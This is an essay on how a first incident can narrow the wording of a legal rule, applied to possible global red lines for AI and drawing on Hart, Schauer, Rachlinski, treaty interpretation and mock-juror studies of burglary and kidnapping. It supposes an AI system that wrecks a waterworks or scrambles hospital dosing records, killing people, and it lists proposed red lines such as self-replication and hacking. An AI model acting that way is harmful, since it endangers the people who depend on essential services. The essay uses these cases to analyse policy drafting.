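# How a First Incident Can Narrow a Legal Definition, and What This Means for AI Red Lines

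## What does it mean for a first incident to narrow a legal term?

Governments often write a law or treaty soon after a disaster or crime, and courts and officials go on reading it with that event in mind. The event gives them both the reason for the rule and a detailed picture of what it forbids. Some of those details explain why the event was so bad, while others are incidental. When an incidental detail becomes a condition of the rule, the rule misses later cases that may be just as bad. This matters for artificial intelligence because governments are discussing international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and they may settle the wording after something has gone badly wrong.

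In a hypothetical case, a state agency tests an AI system and then puts it to work. One night the system disables a waterworks, wrecking the pumps, and 60 people die. Governments meet within weeks and agree that no state shall operate an AI system that, in a single event, physically damages essential infrastructure and kills 50 or more people. Every part of the ban fits the waterworks incident. Probably nobody at the meeting objects, since everyone there is thinking about that incident.

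Now suppose the purpose of the ban is to protect people from AI systems that knock out the services they need to stay alive. Each of its four conditions lets something through:

- **Physical damage.** The agency's system scrambles the dosing records of a hospital network, and 60 patients die overnight from wrong doses. Every machine in the hospitals still works, so the ban does not apply.
- **Many deaths.** The system wrecks a second waterworks in exactly the same way, but emergency crews bring in clean water by morning and only three people die. The conduct is the same and the luck is better.
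- **A state operator.** A private company runs the system.
- **A single event.** The system slowly wears out the pumps in 200 towns over five years, and one person dies in each. That makes 200 deaths, and no single event comes anywhere near 50.

The system also acted after dark, and the agency had tested it, but neither fact matters under the ban. A drafter could have made the tests matter, for instance by limiting the ban to operators who had some warning of what their system might do. So people choose which details of an incident end up in the rule, sometimes without noticing.

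### The terms

The waterworks disaster is the *founding incident* of this ban, meaning the event that prompted a rule or that people treat as its first clear breach. It is also likely to become the *paradigm case*, the example that everyone agrees a legal term covers and with which they compare other cases. But a rule may have a paradigm case without any famous event behind it, and a later event may make people forget the founding incident.

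An *incidental feature* is a fact of the founding incident that is irrelevant to the rule's purpose. *Narrowing* means treating an incidental feature as a condition of the rule, so that the rule doesn't cover cases without it. The opposite error, *over-extension*, is applying the lesson of one case to cases that differ in ways that matter. A government would be over-extending if it reacted to the waterworks incident by banning water companies from using any AI, even a program that only predicts when pipes will need replacing.

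A *red line* is a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that is intended to have no exceptions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by outside contributors on the OECD's website, distinguishes limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what an AI system may do, whoever asks. For example, a ban on using AI for mass surveillance limits people, while a requirement that a system refuse all requests for help with biological weapons limits the system. For limits on systems, the essay recommends that developers prove before release that their product will not cross the line.

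The waterworks ban fits that idea poorly because no developer can test in advance whether a system will kill 50 people or 49.

It would also miss most of the red lines people have proposed. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on the future of AI, lists nine candidate limits on AI behaviour, without endorsing any of them as law. Two concern direct physical attacks on humans and advice on weapons of mass destruction. The other seven are self-replication, breaking into computer systems, impersonating a human, defamation, unauthorised surveillance, leaking private information and discrimination. An AI system can do any of those seven without breaking a pump or killing anybody, and a private operator can be responsible as easily as a state.

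### Hart's park

The standard account of how a rule relates to its clearest example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word such as "vehicle" must have some standard instance that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate. Around this "core of settled meaning" is what he called a penumbra of uncertain cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Logic alone does not settle these cases, so somebody has to decide them and take responsibility for the decision.

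Hart went further in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* (1961), a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*. He compared teaching a standard by example with teaching it in words. If a father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave, the boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses or whether the hat must go under the seat. Hart thought that stating a rule, such as that every man and boy must take off his hat, removes less of this uncertainty than it appears to. In a doubtful case, the words of the rule do little more than mark out the plain case as an example. The person deciding has to ask whether the new case is enough like the plain one in the respects that matter, just as the boy had to work out which details of his father's example mattered.

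That question is also the question about the waterworks. Is the broken pump like the hat, or like the hand that took it off?

Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reads Hart as tying a rule's plain case to the problem that legislators and the public have in mind when the rule comes into force. For the rule against vehicles in the park, that problem is ordinary cars, buses and motorcycles driving through it. Interpreting the rule is then much like inferring a rule from that example. If lawmakers had one notorious event in mind instead of everyday traffic, interpreters would presumably infer the rule from that event in the same way.

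Unlike Hart's plain cases, which are familiar and recur, a founding incident may happen only once, and this probably makes the problem worse. Everybody has seen enough cars to know that their colour is irrelevant. But with only one waterworks case, nobody has seen the features vary, so it is harder to tell which of them could have been different without changing the verdict.

Hart used the term "formalism" for the habit of settling such questions too early. A formalist judge picks certain features of the plain case and insists that they are both necessary and sufficient for the rule to apply. Hart mostly objected to treating them as sufficient, because the judge must then apply the rule to anything that has those features, even where this defeats the rule's purpose. That is close to over-extension. Narrowing happens when the judge treats the features as necessary and excludes cases that lack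 them, even where the rule's purpose would cover those cases.

Judges do not have to reason like this. Bix argues that Hart's point was mainly about policy: courts should apply rules in a way that leaves them some discretion. On this reading, Hart was not deriving that discretion from the nature of language. If Bix is right, the words "vehicle" and "damage" do not themselves require a narrow reading.

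According to Schauer (2008), Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic on this subject, took Hart to be claiming that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core of a rule. Fuller answered with a counterexample in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck has all the expected features of a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a rule against vehicles should keep out a monument. The scrambled hospital records present the opposite problem, since they lack one of the expected features but perhaps should be covered anyway. In both cases, the argument depends on what the rule is for.

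### A test in four parts

It is easy to look at any narrow rule, find a famous event that resembles it, and blame the event. A claim of narrowing therefore has to meet four requirements:

1. The incident had the feature.
2. The text of the rule, or the way officials and courts apply it, requires the feature.
3. The purpose of the rule does not need it.
4. The record shows that the incident put it there, and not older doctrine or political bargaining.

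The requirement about the incident is usually simple to check. The requirement about text and application covers both conditions written into a ban and conditions that exist only in how governments enforce it. The waterworks ban, for example, names physical damage in its text. A ban on "serious harm" would not mention physical damage, but it would require it in practice if every government that enforced the ban for twenty years acted only when something had broken.

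Purpose is harder to establish because, as Hart observed, lawmakers' aims are incomplete. People who ban vehicles to keep a park peaceful have decided that peace matters more than driving through it, but not whether peace matters more than a child's electric toy car, because they never thought about toy cars. Similarly, the governments that met after the waterworks incident may never have considered slow harm across 200 towns. Someone who says the purpose "obviously" covers such harm might just be describing the rule they would have liked. It is safer to take the purpose from what lawmakers wrote and said at the time, and to admit it when they disagreed.

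The death toll could be part of a red line's purpose or incidental to it. According to the World Economic Forum article, breaking a red line should involve severe harm that societies clearly regard as unacceptable. On that view, some *threshold*, meaning an amount or kind of harm that must be present before a rule applies, is part of the purpose. The number 50 might still be incidental if the drafters chose it only because 60 people had died.

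Many claims of narrowing are likely to fail the requirement about the record. Treaties are mostly agreements between states, so drafters might have written "no state shall" whatever had happened at the waterworks. If a draft from the year before already covered only states, the incident did not add the condition that the operator be a state. Bargaining can also make it look as if the incident narrowed the term. A government with risky systems of its own might have held out for a threshold of 50 deaths when everyone else wanted ten. By contrast, suppose a draft originally banned AI systems that "disrupt essential services", and delegates changed the words to "physically damage" after spending a week looking at photographs of wrecked pumps. Minutes showing that they gave the pumps as their reason would be good evidence of narrowing.

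The test is strict and will miss some real cases, since negotiators often do their most important work in private. It also does not settle whether a narrow rule is a bad one. Hart thought every legal system balances the certainty of fixed rules against the freedom to decide hard cases as they come up. He also thought fixed rules work well where one fact, such as a killing, nearly always outweighs the other circumstances. People can at least apply a ban that specifies a death toll, and governments might refuse to sign anything vaguer.

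Scholarship on crises in international law gives some independent reason to expect incidents to have this kind of influence. Charlesworth, a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in *International Law: A Discipline of Crisis* that international lawyers tend to develop their field by concentrating on crises, and that this impoverishes it. Her case study was the reaction to NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. A later lecture, *From crisis to epoch*, also argues that thinking in terms of crises narrows the agenda of international law. This work supports the idea that dramatic events capture attention, but it leaves open whether they shape the terms of a rule, because lawyers could concentrate on crises and still write broad rules.

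### Where AI law stands

As of early December 2026, no binding worldwide treaty sets red lines for AI. In September, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*), and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines in a speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*).

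The nearest thing to a general treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty aimed at making the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its 21 signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified it, in May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date of entry into force for any party. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028. *UN Talks on AI Killer Robots End With No Binding Rules* (Faisal, 2026) reported that around 100 countries had wanted negotiations on binding rules.

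Some binding law exists below the global level. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, including public social scoring, and a few existing laws contain thresholds of harm. But the wording of any global red line is still undecided. In the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 but left the choice of lines to them, as Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* noted.

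For AI, the argument is partly a forecast. People can check historical records to see whether past incidents narrowed past rules, but nobody has yet written the global red line that an AI incident might narrow, and the incident itself may not have happened yet. Current proposals cover many different dangers. If governments agreed on one of these proposals before any disaster, no founding incident would have shaped its wording, though the first famous breach could still shape how they applied it.

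## How does a detail of an incident become a condition in the law?

The waterworks ban got all its conditions in one meeting, but most rules take longer. First, someone notices an incident and treats it as a reason for law. Then drafters write a text, governments or legislators negotiate it, and courts and officials interpret it and decide what evidence they will accept. An incidental detail can enter the rule at any of these stages, and people can also remove it later.

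Most of the relevant scholarship is about American domestic law, and much of it is about judges, who make rules while settling disputes. It applies only partly to treaties, because a judge can impose a rule on the losing party, but a state can decline to sign a treaty.

### Which incidents people notice

The events that lead to rules are rarely ordinary. In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) trace how this happens in litigation. Ordinary events seldom cause disputes, ordinary disputes seldom reach a court, and ordinary lawsuits tend to settle before an appeal court can announce a rule. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a tobacco company that settles two dozen claims, accepts defeat in a dozen more, and appeals only the case in which the warnings were especially obvious and the plaintiff kept smoking after falling ill. The judges then base the rule on the case the company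 chose.

News coverage also filters which incidents people hear about. Restaurant owners heard about the verdict against McDonald's over a hot coffee spill, but few would have heard about the coffee claims that courts dismissed or the billions of cups that hurt nobody. Something similar presumably happens with disasters and treaties. A wrecked waterworks makes the news within the hour, but pumps that wear out slowly in 200 towns may never be reported, so nobody drafts a rule with them in mind.

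Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) examines how a vivid case affects the person making a rule. In the common law, a court decides the case first and works out the principle afterwards. Schauer suspected that this was a defect, though the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had considered it a merit. A rule-maker has to guess what future cases will look like, and a judge deciding one case is likely to guess that they will resemble it. Psychologists call the underlying habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind the availability heuristic. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane, for example, will overestimate the chance of another. A related problem, representativeness, is that people assume the case in front of them is typical of its kind.

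According to Schauer, two other effects make this worse. One is anchoring, in which people who start from a particular figure or example adjust too little when they move on to others, even after a warning. The other is that having to reach a decision can narrow attention. People absorbed in a task miss things in plain view, as pilots busy with their controls have failed to notice other aircraft. Similarly, a judge absorbed in getting one dispute right may not think hard about the many that will follow.

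His best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over an advertisement that civil rights leaders placed in the newspaper. The advertisement's factual errors were mostly trivial, and it probably did his reputation little harm, but an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper and held that any public official who sues for libel must show with convincing clarity that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

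Schauer and Zeckhauser think the Court would almost certainly have written a different rule if its first case had been a typical one, such as a newspaper accusing a local official of financial misconduct. They point out that no other country has followed the Court's rule. This is suggestive, but other countries also lack the First Amendment, and their claim about the Court is still a guess about a case it did not have. Schauer says only that the odd facts produced the rule, not that the rule is wrong.

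Even if he is right, *Sullivan* is not an example of narrowing. The Court took a rule that suited one abusive lawsuit and applied it to every official's libel claim, when it could have protected only statements about civil rights or only paid advertisements.

Schauer and Zeckhauser call this error the "penumbra problem". They compare a case to an object that casts a shadow. A policy should cover the situations inside the shadow, those that closely resemble the case in the respects that matter. But a famous case seems to cast a bigger shadow than it really does, so the policy spreads into the half-lit area around the edge, where the lessons of the case don't apply. Unlike Hart's penumbra of doubtful cases, theirs contains cases that the policy should have left alone. The penumbra problem is therefore over-extension, and it is a mistake to cite *The Trouble with Cases* to show that famous incidents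 make legal definitions too narrow.

### Drafting and bargaining

Legislators have no dispute to settle, so in principle they could look at the whole range of cases before writing a law, but often they don't. Schauer and Zeckhauser list many American laws named after victims. Megan's Law, on the registration of released sex offenders, followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl in New Jersey. The Brady Law, on gun control, is named after President Reagan's press secretary, James Brady, whom a gunman severely injured in an attempt on the president's life. Attacks on presidents are not representative of gun crime. Legislators may know that a case is atypical and pass the law anyway, because voters are outraged and it is hard to vote against a memorial to the victim.

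Naming a law after a victim shows what prompted it, but is weak evidence that the victim's circumstances limit its scope. The Brady Law, for example, doesn't apply only to people who try to assassinate presidents. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that a law is very unlikely to fail the particular people whose stories its supporters told. The founding incident will therefore nearly always fall inside the rule, but this doesn't determine how much else does.

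Whether a detail becomes a condition depends partly on what people think the incident was an example of, and they may disagree completely. In July 2009 a police sergeant, James Crowley, arrested the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates at Gates's own home after a passer-by reported a possible burglary. Some commentators saw this as racial profiling, while others saw an unfair attack on a conscientious officer who taught his colleagues how to avoid profiling. Delegates looking at photographs of the waterworks could split in the same way, some seeing broken machinery and others a town without water. Whoever writes the first draft has a good deal of influence over which of these the treaty is about.

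Rachlinski observes in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* that legislatures acting after a disaster tend to adopt some measure to prevent precisely the same harm. He compares this to overfitting in statistics, where an equation fits one set of data so closely that it reproduces chance features of the data along with the pattern, and so predicts new data badly. Legislatures have no test for a law comparable to the ones statisticians use to check how well an equation fits.

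His example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers had built over thousands of barrels of chemical waste. By the late 1970s the waste was leaking into gardens and basements. Congress responded with a law known as CERCLA, which made past and present landowners, and anyone who had dumped waste at a site, liable for cleaning it up, however careful they had been. This suited Love Canal, where many families had unknowingly bought land from one solvent, easily identified company. At many other sites, some of the companies had gone bankrupt and the rest had to pay their share. The law also set cleanup standards that made sense for land under homes but were wasteful on empty land. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous-waste disposal sixteenth among the country's environmental problems, while the public ranked chemical waste first.

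Rachlinski argues that availability explains why Congress acted on waste sites, but not why the law fitted them so badly. He blames the poor fit on the tailoring. This is close to narrowing, but CERCLA's scope was broad. Congress copied the remedy from Love Canal and applied it to places that were nothing like Love Canal. A narrowed CERCLA would have covered only waste under houses, or only waste that a single company had dumped. The example therefore mixes the two errors, and it shows that a detail of an incident can enter a law without becoming a condition of it.

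Treaties add a stage that makes conditions more likely, because every state has to consent. Suppose that after the waterworks disaster, one government has large private AI companies and will not accept limits on private operators. Another runs covert operations against foreign databases and will not accept a ban that covers scrambled records. Neither can decently oppose a ban on what happened at the waterworks. If each can veto anything broader, the treaty will ban roughly the facts of the incident, even though no delegate thought those details were what made it wrong.

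The incident affected where the treaty's limits fell, even though the governments' existing interests would have limited it anyway. If the first disaster had been the scrambled hospital records, the second government would have found it much harder to insist on physical damage. A claim that an incident narrowed a definition through bargaining depends on that comparison, and it requires evidence that some state conceded, or refused to, because of what the incident had or hadn't proved. Hard negotiation may instead produce broad language, because vague words let every government sign while privately reading them its own way.

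### Interpretation and proof

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the main rules for reading a treaty when people later disagree about what it covers. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read the treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes the preamble and any annexes. The interpreter must also take into account later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law.

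Under Article 32, drafting history only supplements the interpretation reached under Article 31. An interpreter may use the preparatory work, such as earlier drafts and minutes, and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty to confirm that interpretation. The interpreter may use this material to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

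The founding incident is one of those circumstances, so officially an interpreter considers it late. Suppose the waterworks treaty bans AI systems that "damage essential infrastructure" and omits the word "physically". The ordinary meaning could either include or exclude a system that scrambles a hospital's dosing records. If the preamble gives the treaty's aim as protecting the services people need to stay alive, that purpose favours including it. If the preamble describes the destruction of the waterworks and resolves that it must never happen again, the answer is less clear, and the interpreter may well turn to minutes that mostly discuss wrecked pumps. If governments reacted only to broken machines for twenty years, that could also support the narrow reading, in which only physical damage counts. But it would have to show that the parties agreed on that reading, since governments sometimes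 keep quiet to avoid a quarrel.

So the Vienna rules slightly discourage narrowing when the text is general, but do little to prevent it when the text is specific. An interpreter can use a treaty's purpose to choose between possible meanings, but not to remove the word "physically".

Lists are particularly risky because lawyers have a traditional canon, *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), under which general words at the end of a list cover only things like those listed. The Vienna Convention does not mention it, but international lawyers use it too. Suppose a treaty bans attacks against "pumps, pipes, dams and other essential systems". A database of medical doses is surely an essential system, but the canon doesn't settle whether it is of the same kind as a dam. It is if the kind is "things people need to survive", but not if the kind is "large pieces of equipment". A drafter who lists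 the parts of the waterworks therefore risks a narrow reading of the general words, which were meant to widen the ban. Adding "whether or not similar to the above" would make that reading much harder to justify.

Even if the text covers slow or scattered harm, somebody still has to prove it, and the founding incident may have shaped what officials expect proof to look like. The waterworks incident involved a broken pump, a time of failure and a log that led back to one agency, but the deaths across 200 towns might appear only as a rise in a mortality rate.

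Courts have long been uneasy about statistical evidence, and Schauer suggests that one bad case made this worse. In *People v. Collins* (1968), California prosecutors used a statistician's evidence based on unfounded probabilities. The state's Supreme Court responded with a general scepticism about statistical evidence that would be reasonable only if most such evidence were equally inept. If so, drawing too broad a lesson from one case can have the same effect as narrowing another rule, because some harms can be proved only with statistics. But the distrust is older than *Collins*. Rachlinski cites a 1945 Massachusetts decision in which the court refused to hold a bus company liable for an accident merely because it owned most of the buses in the town. A demand for individual proof may therefore come from ordinary legal tradition rather than from a particular incident.

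### Which error to expect

A salient case might make a rule too wide or too narrow, so a theory that allows for both must say when to expect each if it is to predict anything. Some conditions seem to favour one or the other. Availability makes people think a danger is common, so it should make rules too wide when the incident mainly alerts people to the danger and one body can act alone, as the Supreme Court did in *Sullivan*. A rule is more likely to be too narrow when the incident becomes the model for it: drafters describe the incident in the text, reluctant states refuse to go beyond it, or officials ask of each later case whether it is as bad as the first.

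These conditions are an inference, since Schauer and Zeckhauser predict over-extension and do not explain narrowing. Schauer presents his cases as an "existence theorem", meaning they show that distortion can happen, not how often. He also admits that he may have thought of his examples because they are vivid.

Sympathy also matters, separately from the incident's details. Rachlinski describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon in which people decided whether an internet bulletin board was like a newspaper. If it was, a man accused of posting defamatory messages would have more protection. People who had read good things about his character tended to find in his favour, and they also shifted towards the answer about bulletin boards that supported that result. Officials who want to excuse an ally could presumably come to believe in the same way that a hospital database is not like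 a dam.

Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, turned this kind of pressure into a mathematical model. The court in the model means well and knows what the ideal rule is, but it wants two things: a good rule for the future and the right result today. Its payoff is

U = −|r − H| + e · 1{d = d_H}

Here r is the rule the court announces and H is the ideal rule, so the first term is what the court loses by departing from the ideal. The court gains e, the importance of the present dispute, if its decision d matches the ideal decision d_H, and nothing otherwise.

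If the law can take account of every relevant fact, the two aims never conflict and the court announces the ideal rule. They can conflict when there is what Shahshahani calls a special hardship, a fact that matters but that the rule cannot mention, perhaps because it would be too hard to prove. Each case then has two facts, x₁ and the hardship x₂, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ideal law compares them, but the actual rule can only set a cut-off for x₁.

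Suppose x₁ is the harm that someone causes, x₂ is the strength of their excuse, and an act should be lawful when the excuse outweighs the harm. The best available rule bans all harm above 0.5, which gives the right answer in three quarters of possible cases. When that rule gives the wrong answer in the case at hand, the court will abandon it if e is greater than |x₁ − 0.5|, the distance the court would have to move the cut-off.

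In this example, e is 0.25 and the cut-off starts at 0.5. A defendant who caused harm of 0.6 and has an excuse of 0.7 ought to go free, so the court raises the cut-off to 0.6, and the ban covers less conduct for everyone. A defendant who caused harm of 0.4 and has an excuse of 0.3 ought to lose, so the court lowers the cut-off to 0.4, and the ban covers more. A defendant who caused harm of 0.9 and has an excuse of 0.95 also ought to go free, but the court would have to raise the cut-off by 0.4. That is more than e, so the court accepts the wrong result instead.

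In this model, cases without a special hardship never make bad law. Among cases with one, important cases and close cases are more likely to distort the rule, but close cases distort it less because a small shift in the rule is enough to change the result.

This counts against the idea that an appalling incident narrows a rule. The waterworks disaster has a harm near 1 and no excuse, so it is already a violation under a cut-off of 0.5, and the court has no reason to raise the cut-off to 0.9. The model does not explain why negotiators who would otherwise have chosen a threshold of ten deaths should choose 50 because 60 people died. The court in the model also cannot add a new condition, such as physical damage, because it can only move a cut-off along an existing scale. If horrifying incidents do narrow rules, the cause must be something else, such as copying or bargaining.

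Shahshahani also considers a campaigning lawyer who cares only about the future rule and can pass up one case in the hope of a better one. Even when this lawyer wants a rule far from the ideal, a modest power to choose cases produces better law on average than random selection, because the cases the lawyer rejects also tend to be bad by the standard of the ideal rule. But a lawyer with extreme aims and enough power to hold out for the perfect case makes the law worse than random selection would. Groups that choose which AI incidents to put before governments have a little of the modest kind of power, but they have no such choice over a disaster that is already front-page news.

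### Can later cases repair the rule?

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of Schauer's diagnosis but thinks judges' traditional habits partly correct the problem. A judge who feels bound to search old decisions will come across other sets of facts, including some in which the existing rule worked well. Searching for analogies has the same effect. In one of her examples, two people claim a cave that lies under one person's land and has its entrance on the other's. Earlier cases gave minerals to the owner of the land above them. A judge who likens the cave to minerals has to rely on some wider rule about what lies underground, and so has to consider other kinds of disputes besides those over caves.

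She admits that she has no data. She also concedes that analogies keep rules at a low level of generality and may make the original bias worse by narrowing the judge's inquiry. Courts reasoning by analogy from a wrecked waterworks would quickly extend the rule to a wrecked power station, but they might take decades to extend it to a hospital whose machines all still work.

Later cases sometimes show that details of the first one were incidental. Rachlinski describes *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and one of them hit him. He couldn't prove which, so the court made the two shooters bear the burden of proof. In 1980 a court used that decision to help a woman harmed by a drug that many companies had made. She couldn't tell which company's drug had harmed her. The later court did not treat the guns, the field or the number of defendants as conditions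 of the rule.

Rachlinski thinks courts are good at this. Many courts face the same problem with different facts, higher courts correct lower ones, and lawyers gradually forget the foolish decisions. He concludes, against the usual view, that courts may be better suited to disasters, and legislatures to long-running problems such as tobacco, where they can weigh a mass of research. But he notes that the US Supreme Court has no court above it and no equals to compare itself with, so its mistakes are harder to fix. Mistakes in a global AI treaty would probably be harder still to fix, because there would be a single text, very few cases and perhaps no court. Governments writing such a treaty in the weeks after a catastrophe would also be making law in response to a disaster, which Rachlinski thinks legislatures do badly.

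Mistakes in a rule are also hard to correct because the cases that might expose them often don't reach a judge. Schauer points out that once a rule makes the outcome fairly clear, people who would lose under it tend to settle or never sue. This probably protects narrow rules more than wide ones, since a rule that is too wide restrains people who then have good reason to complain. Under a ban that covers only physical damage, the families of the 60 hospital patients have no claim, and no court would need to hear about the dosing records.

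Schauer advises courts to decide the first case on narrow grounds and wait for more cases before announcing a general rule. This sensibly guards against making the rule too broad, but it depends on a second case arriving. If none does, the narrow first decision remains the only law on the question.

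## Do people apply a defined term by comparing cases with its best-known example?

Lawyers usually treat a definition as a checklist. Any case that meets all the conditions is covered as fully as any other. In the 1970s, psychologists such as Rosch and Mervis (1975) began to argue that ordinary concepts don't work this way. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people largely agreed that some members of a category are better examples than others. For instance, an olive is a fruit, but a less typical one than an apple.

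The usual explanation is that people have a *prototype* of a category, a mental summary of the features its members tend to have. The more of those features something has, the more typical it seems, and people classify typical things faster and more accurately.

Exemplar theory, a rival account, is closer to the idea of a founding incident because it holds that people remember individual examples, such as one notorious burglary, rather than a summary of many. On this account, people compare a new object with each remembered example, add up the similarities for each category and choose the category with the highest total. *Theories of Concept Representation*, a textbook chapter, reports that close similarity to a well-remembered item has a large effect on how people classify a new one. It cites work by Allen and Brooks, who had taught people an explicit rule for sorting the items. A summary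 of one case is just that case, so the two theories probably make much the same predictions about a treaty term with only one incident behind it.

If officials think like this, they will see scrambled hospital records as a poor example of damage to essential infrastructure, even if the definition covers those records. Experiments with mock jurors give the most direct evidence on whether a legal definition can prevent this.

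### Two kinds of burglar

In 1991, the psychologist Vicki Smith published experiments in which participants listed the features of several crimes and got many of them wrong. Her follow-up paper, *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide* (Smith, 1993), reports that they typically described robbery as an armed person taking money or valuables from a home. In law, robbery is taking property from a victim by force or the threat of force. The robber does not need a weapon, the property can be worthless, and the crime can happen anywhere.

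Smith then gave people short stories that all met the legal requirements for a crime. They convicted more often when a story contained more of the features people had listed. Hearing a judge's instructions on the law made no difference.

In the first experiment of the 1993 paper, 85 psychology students listened to recorded instructions and chose verdicts for 12 stories. Smith used the Illinois definition of burglary, which is knowingly entering a building without authority and with intent to commit a felony there. Six of the stories met this definition, four of them typical burglaries and two atypical. In one typical story, Hal picks the lock of a house while the owners are on holiday and leaves with their stereo, television and jewellery. In one atypical story, Art, who has lost his job as a deliveryman, climbs through a window of his former employer's warehouse and tries to burn it down.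 Arson is a felony, so Art is as guilty of burglary as Hal.

Students who heard the definition of burglary convicted in 100% of the typical cases and 39% of the atypical ones. Students who knew only that the charge was burglary convicted in 99% and 22%, respectively. The difference between 39% and 22% was not statistically significant.

To check whether the students just thought the atypical burglars had done something less bad, Smith asked 20 new people to rate how heinous each act was on a seven-point scale. The atypical burglaries averaged 4.58 and the typical ones 4.70, which is practically the same. To check whether the atypical stories seemed to meet the definition, Smith asked another 20 people a separate question about each part of it: whether the defendant knowingly entered a building, whether he lacked authority, and whether he intended a felony. They answered yes to all three in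 88% of the atypical cases and 93% of the typical ones.

So people could see that Art's case met each condition of burglary, yet most students who had heard those conditions would not convict him of it. People may compare a case with their picture of the crime when asked for a single verdict, but not when asked about one condition at a time. Smith did not test this directly, because the people who answered the separate questions gave no verdicts.

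The study included only two atypical burglaries, so the result may depend partly on their details. Some students may have thought Art was guilty of arson and that burglary was the wrong name for the crime. Officials could likewise treat the hospital records as a case of medical negligence and never ask whether the ban applied.

The definition did much more to prevent the opposite error, extending "burglary" to other crimes, than to prevent narrowing. The other six stories were thefts and robberies with no unlawful entry. In one, Roger takes a cassette recorder that somebody has left against a tree in a park. Students without the definition convicted of burglary in 77% of these cases, and students with it in 11%.

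Smith suggests this is because a juror needs to notice only one missing condition to reject a case correctly, but has to check every condition to accept one. Someone who half understands the definition can therefore do well at rejecting cases and badly at accepting them. Smith adds that the stories may not have been varied enough to expose everything the students had misunderstood. If the pattern holds for treaties, a careful definition will do more to stop governments from applying a red line too broadly than to make them recognise an unfamiliar breach.

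### Which instructions help

Two more groups in the burglary experiment heard the definition without the word "burglary". Smith hoped that students who didn't know the crime's name would not call up their picture of it. These groups did better, convicting in 69% and 65% of the atypical cases. But nearly half of the students guessed that the judge was describing "breaking and entering", and they convicted in 82% of the atypical cases, against 60% for students who chose other names. That lucky guess may explain the improvement, since every burglary in the set involved breaking in or something like it.

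The remaining experiments used kidnapping. Under the Illinois definition, secretly confining someone against their will is enough to count as kidnapping. In a typical story, Ken lures a rich couple's son into a car, ties him up in a motel room and demands $500,000. In an atypical one, drug dealers catch an investigator spying on them and lock him in their hideout. All the atypical cases met the definition. The table gives the share of them in which students convicted.

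| Experiment | No definition | Definition | Definition with a further measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (80 students) | 60% | 73% | 65% and 78%, with the name of the crime withheld |
| 3 (60 students) | 55% | 60% | 65%, with an order to disregard how typical the facts seem |
| 4 (94 students) | 57% | 69% | 90%, with corrections of specific false beliefs |

Withholding the name did not work this time, because at least 90% of the students guessed it. Students in the third experiment were explicitly told to base their verdicts on the instructions and not on their own notion of kidnapping, but this had no significant effect either.

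In the fourth experiment, Smith told students that kidnapping does not require a ransom demand, a child victim, a custody battle or a journey to another place. These were the features that people in her earlier research had most often listed, and she corrected them one at a time. Students then convicted in 90% of the atypical cases and 97% of the typical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The corrections did not make them more likely to convict in stories that resembled kidnapping but fell outside the definition, such as a divorced father collecting his daughter on the wrong weekend. They convicted in 16% of those stories, compared with 17% for students who heard only the definition.

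This suggests that stating in a red line that physical damage is not required would achieve more than a general reminder to look beyond the founding incident. But Smith knew which false beliefs to correct because people had already listed them. Delegates who had spent a week with the photographs of the waterworks might not realise that they needed to correct the belief that physical damage is required.

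The kidnapping results also show that students didn't judge by resemblance alone. Even with no definition, they convicted in 60% of the atypical kidnappings but in none of the atypical stories that weren't kidnappings, such as the one about a woman who goes to Jamaica with her lover while her husband reports her missing. Other students had rated the two sets as about equally unlike a typical kidnapping, so the students who gave verdicts evidently knew something about kidnapping that the typicality ratings did not capture. The size of the effect also varies a good deal by crime. Students who heard the definition recognised between 60% and 73% of the atypical kidnappings but only 39% of the atypical burglaries.

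### Genocide, and whether to act

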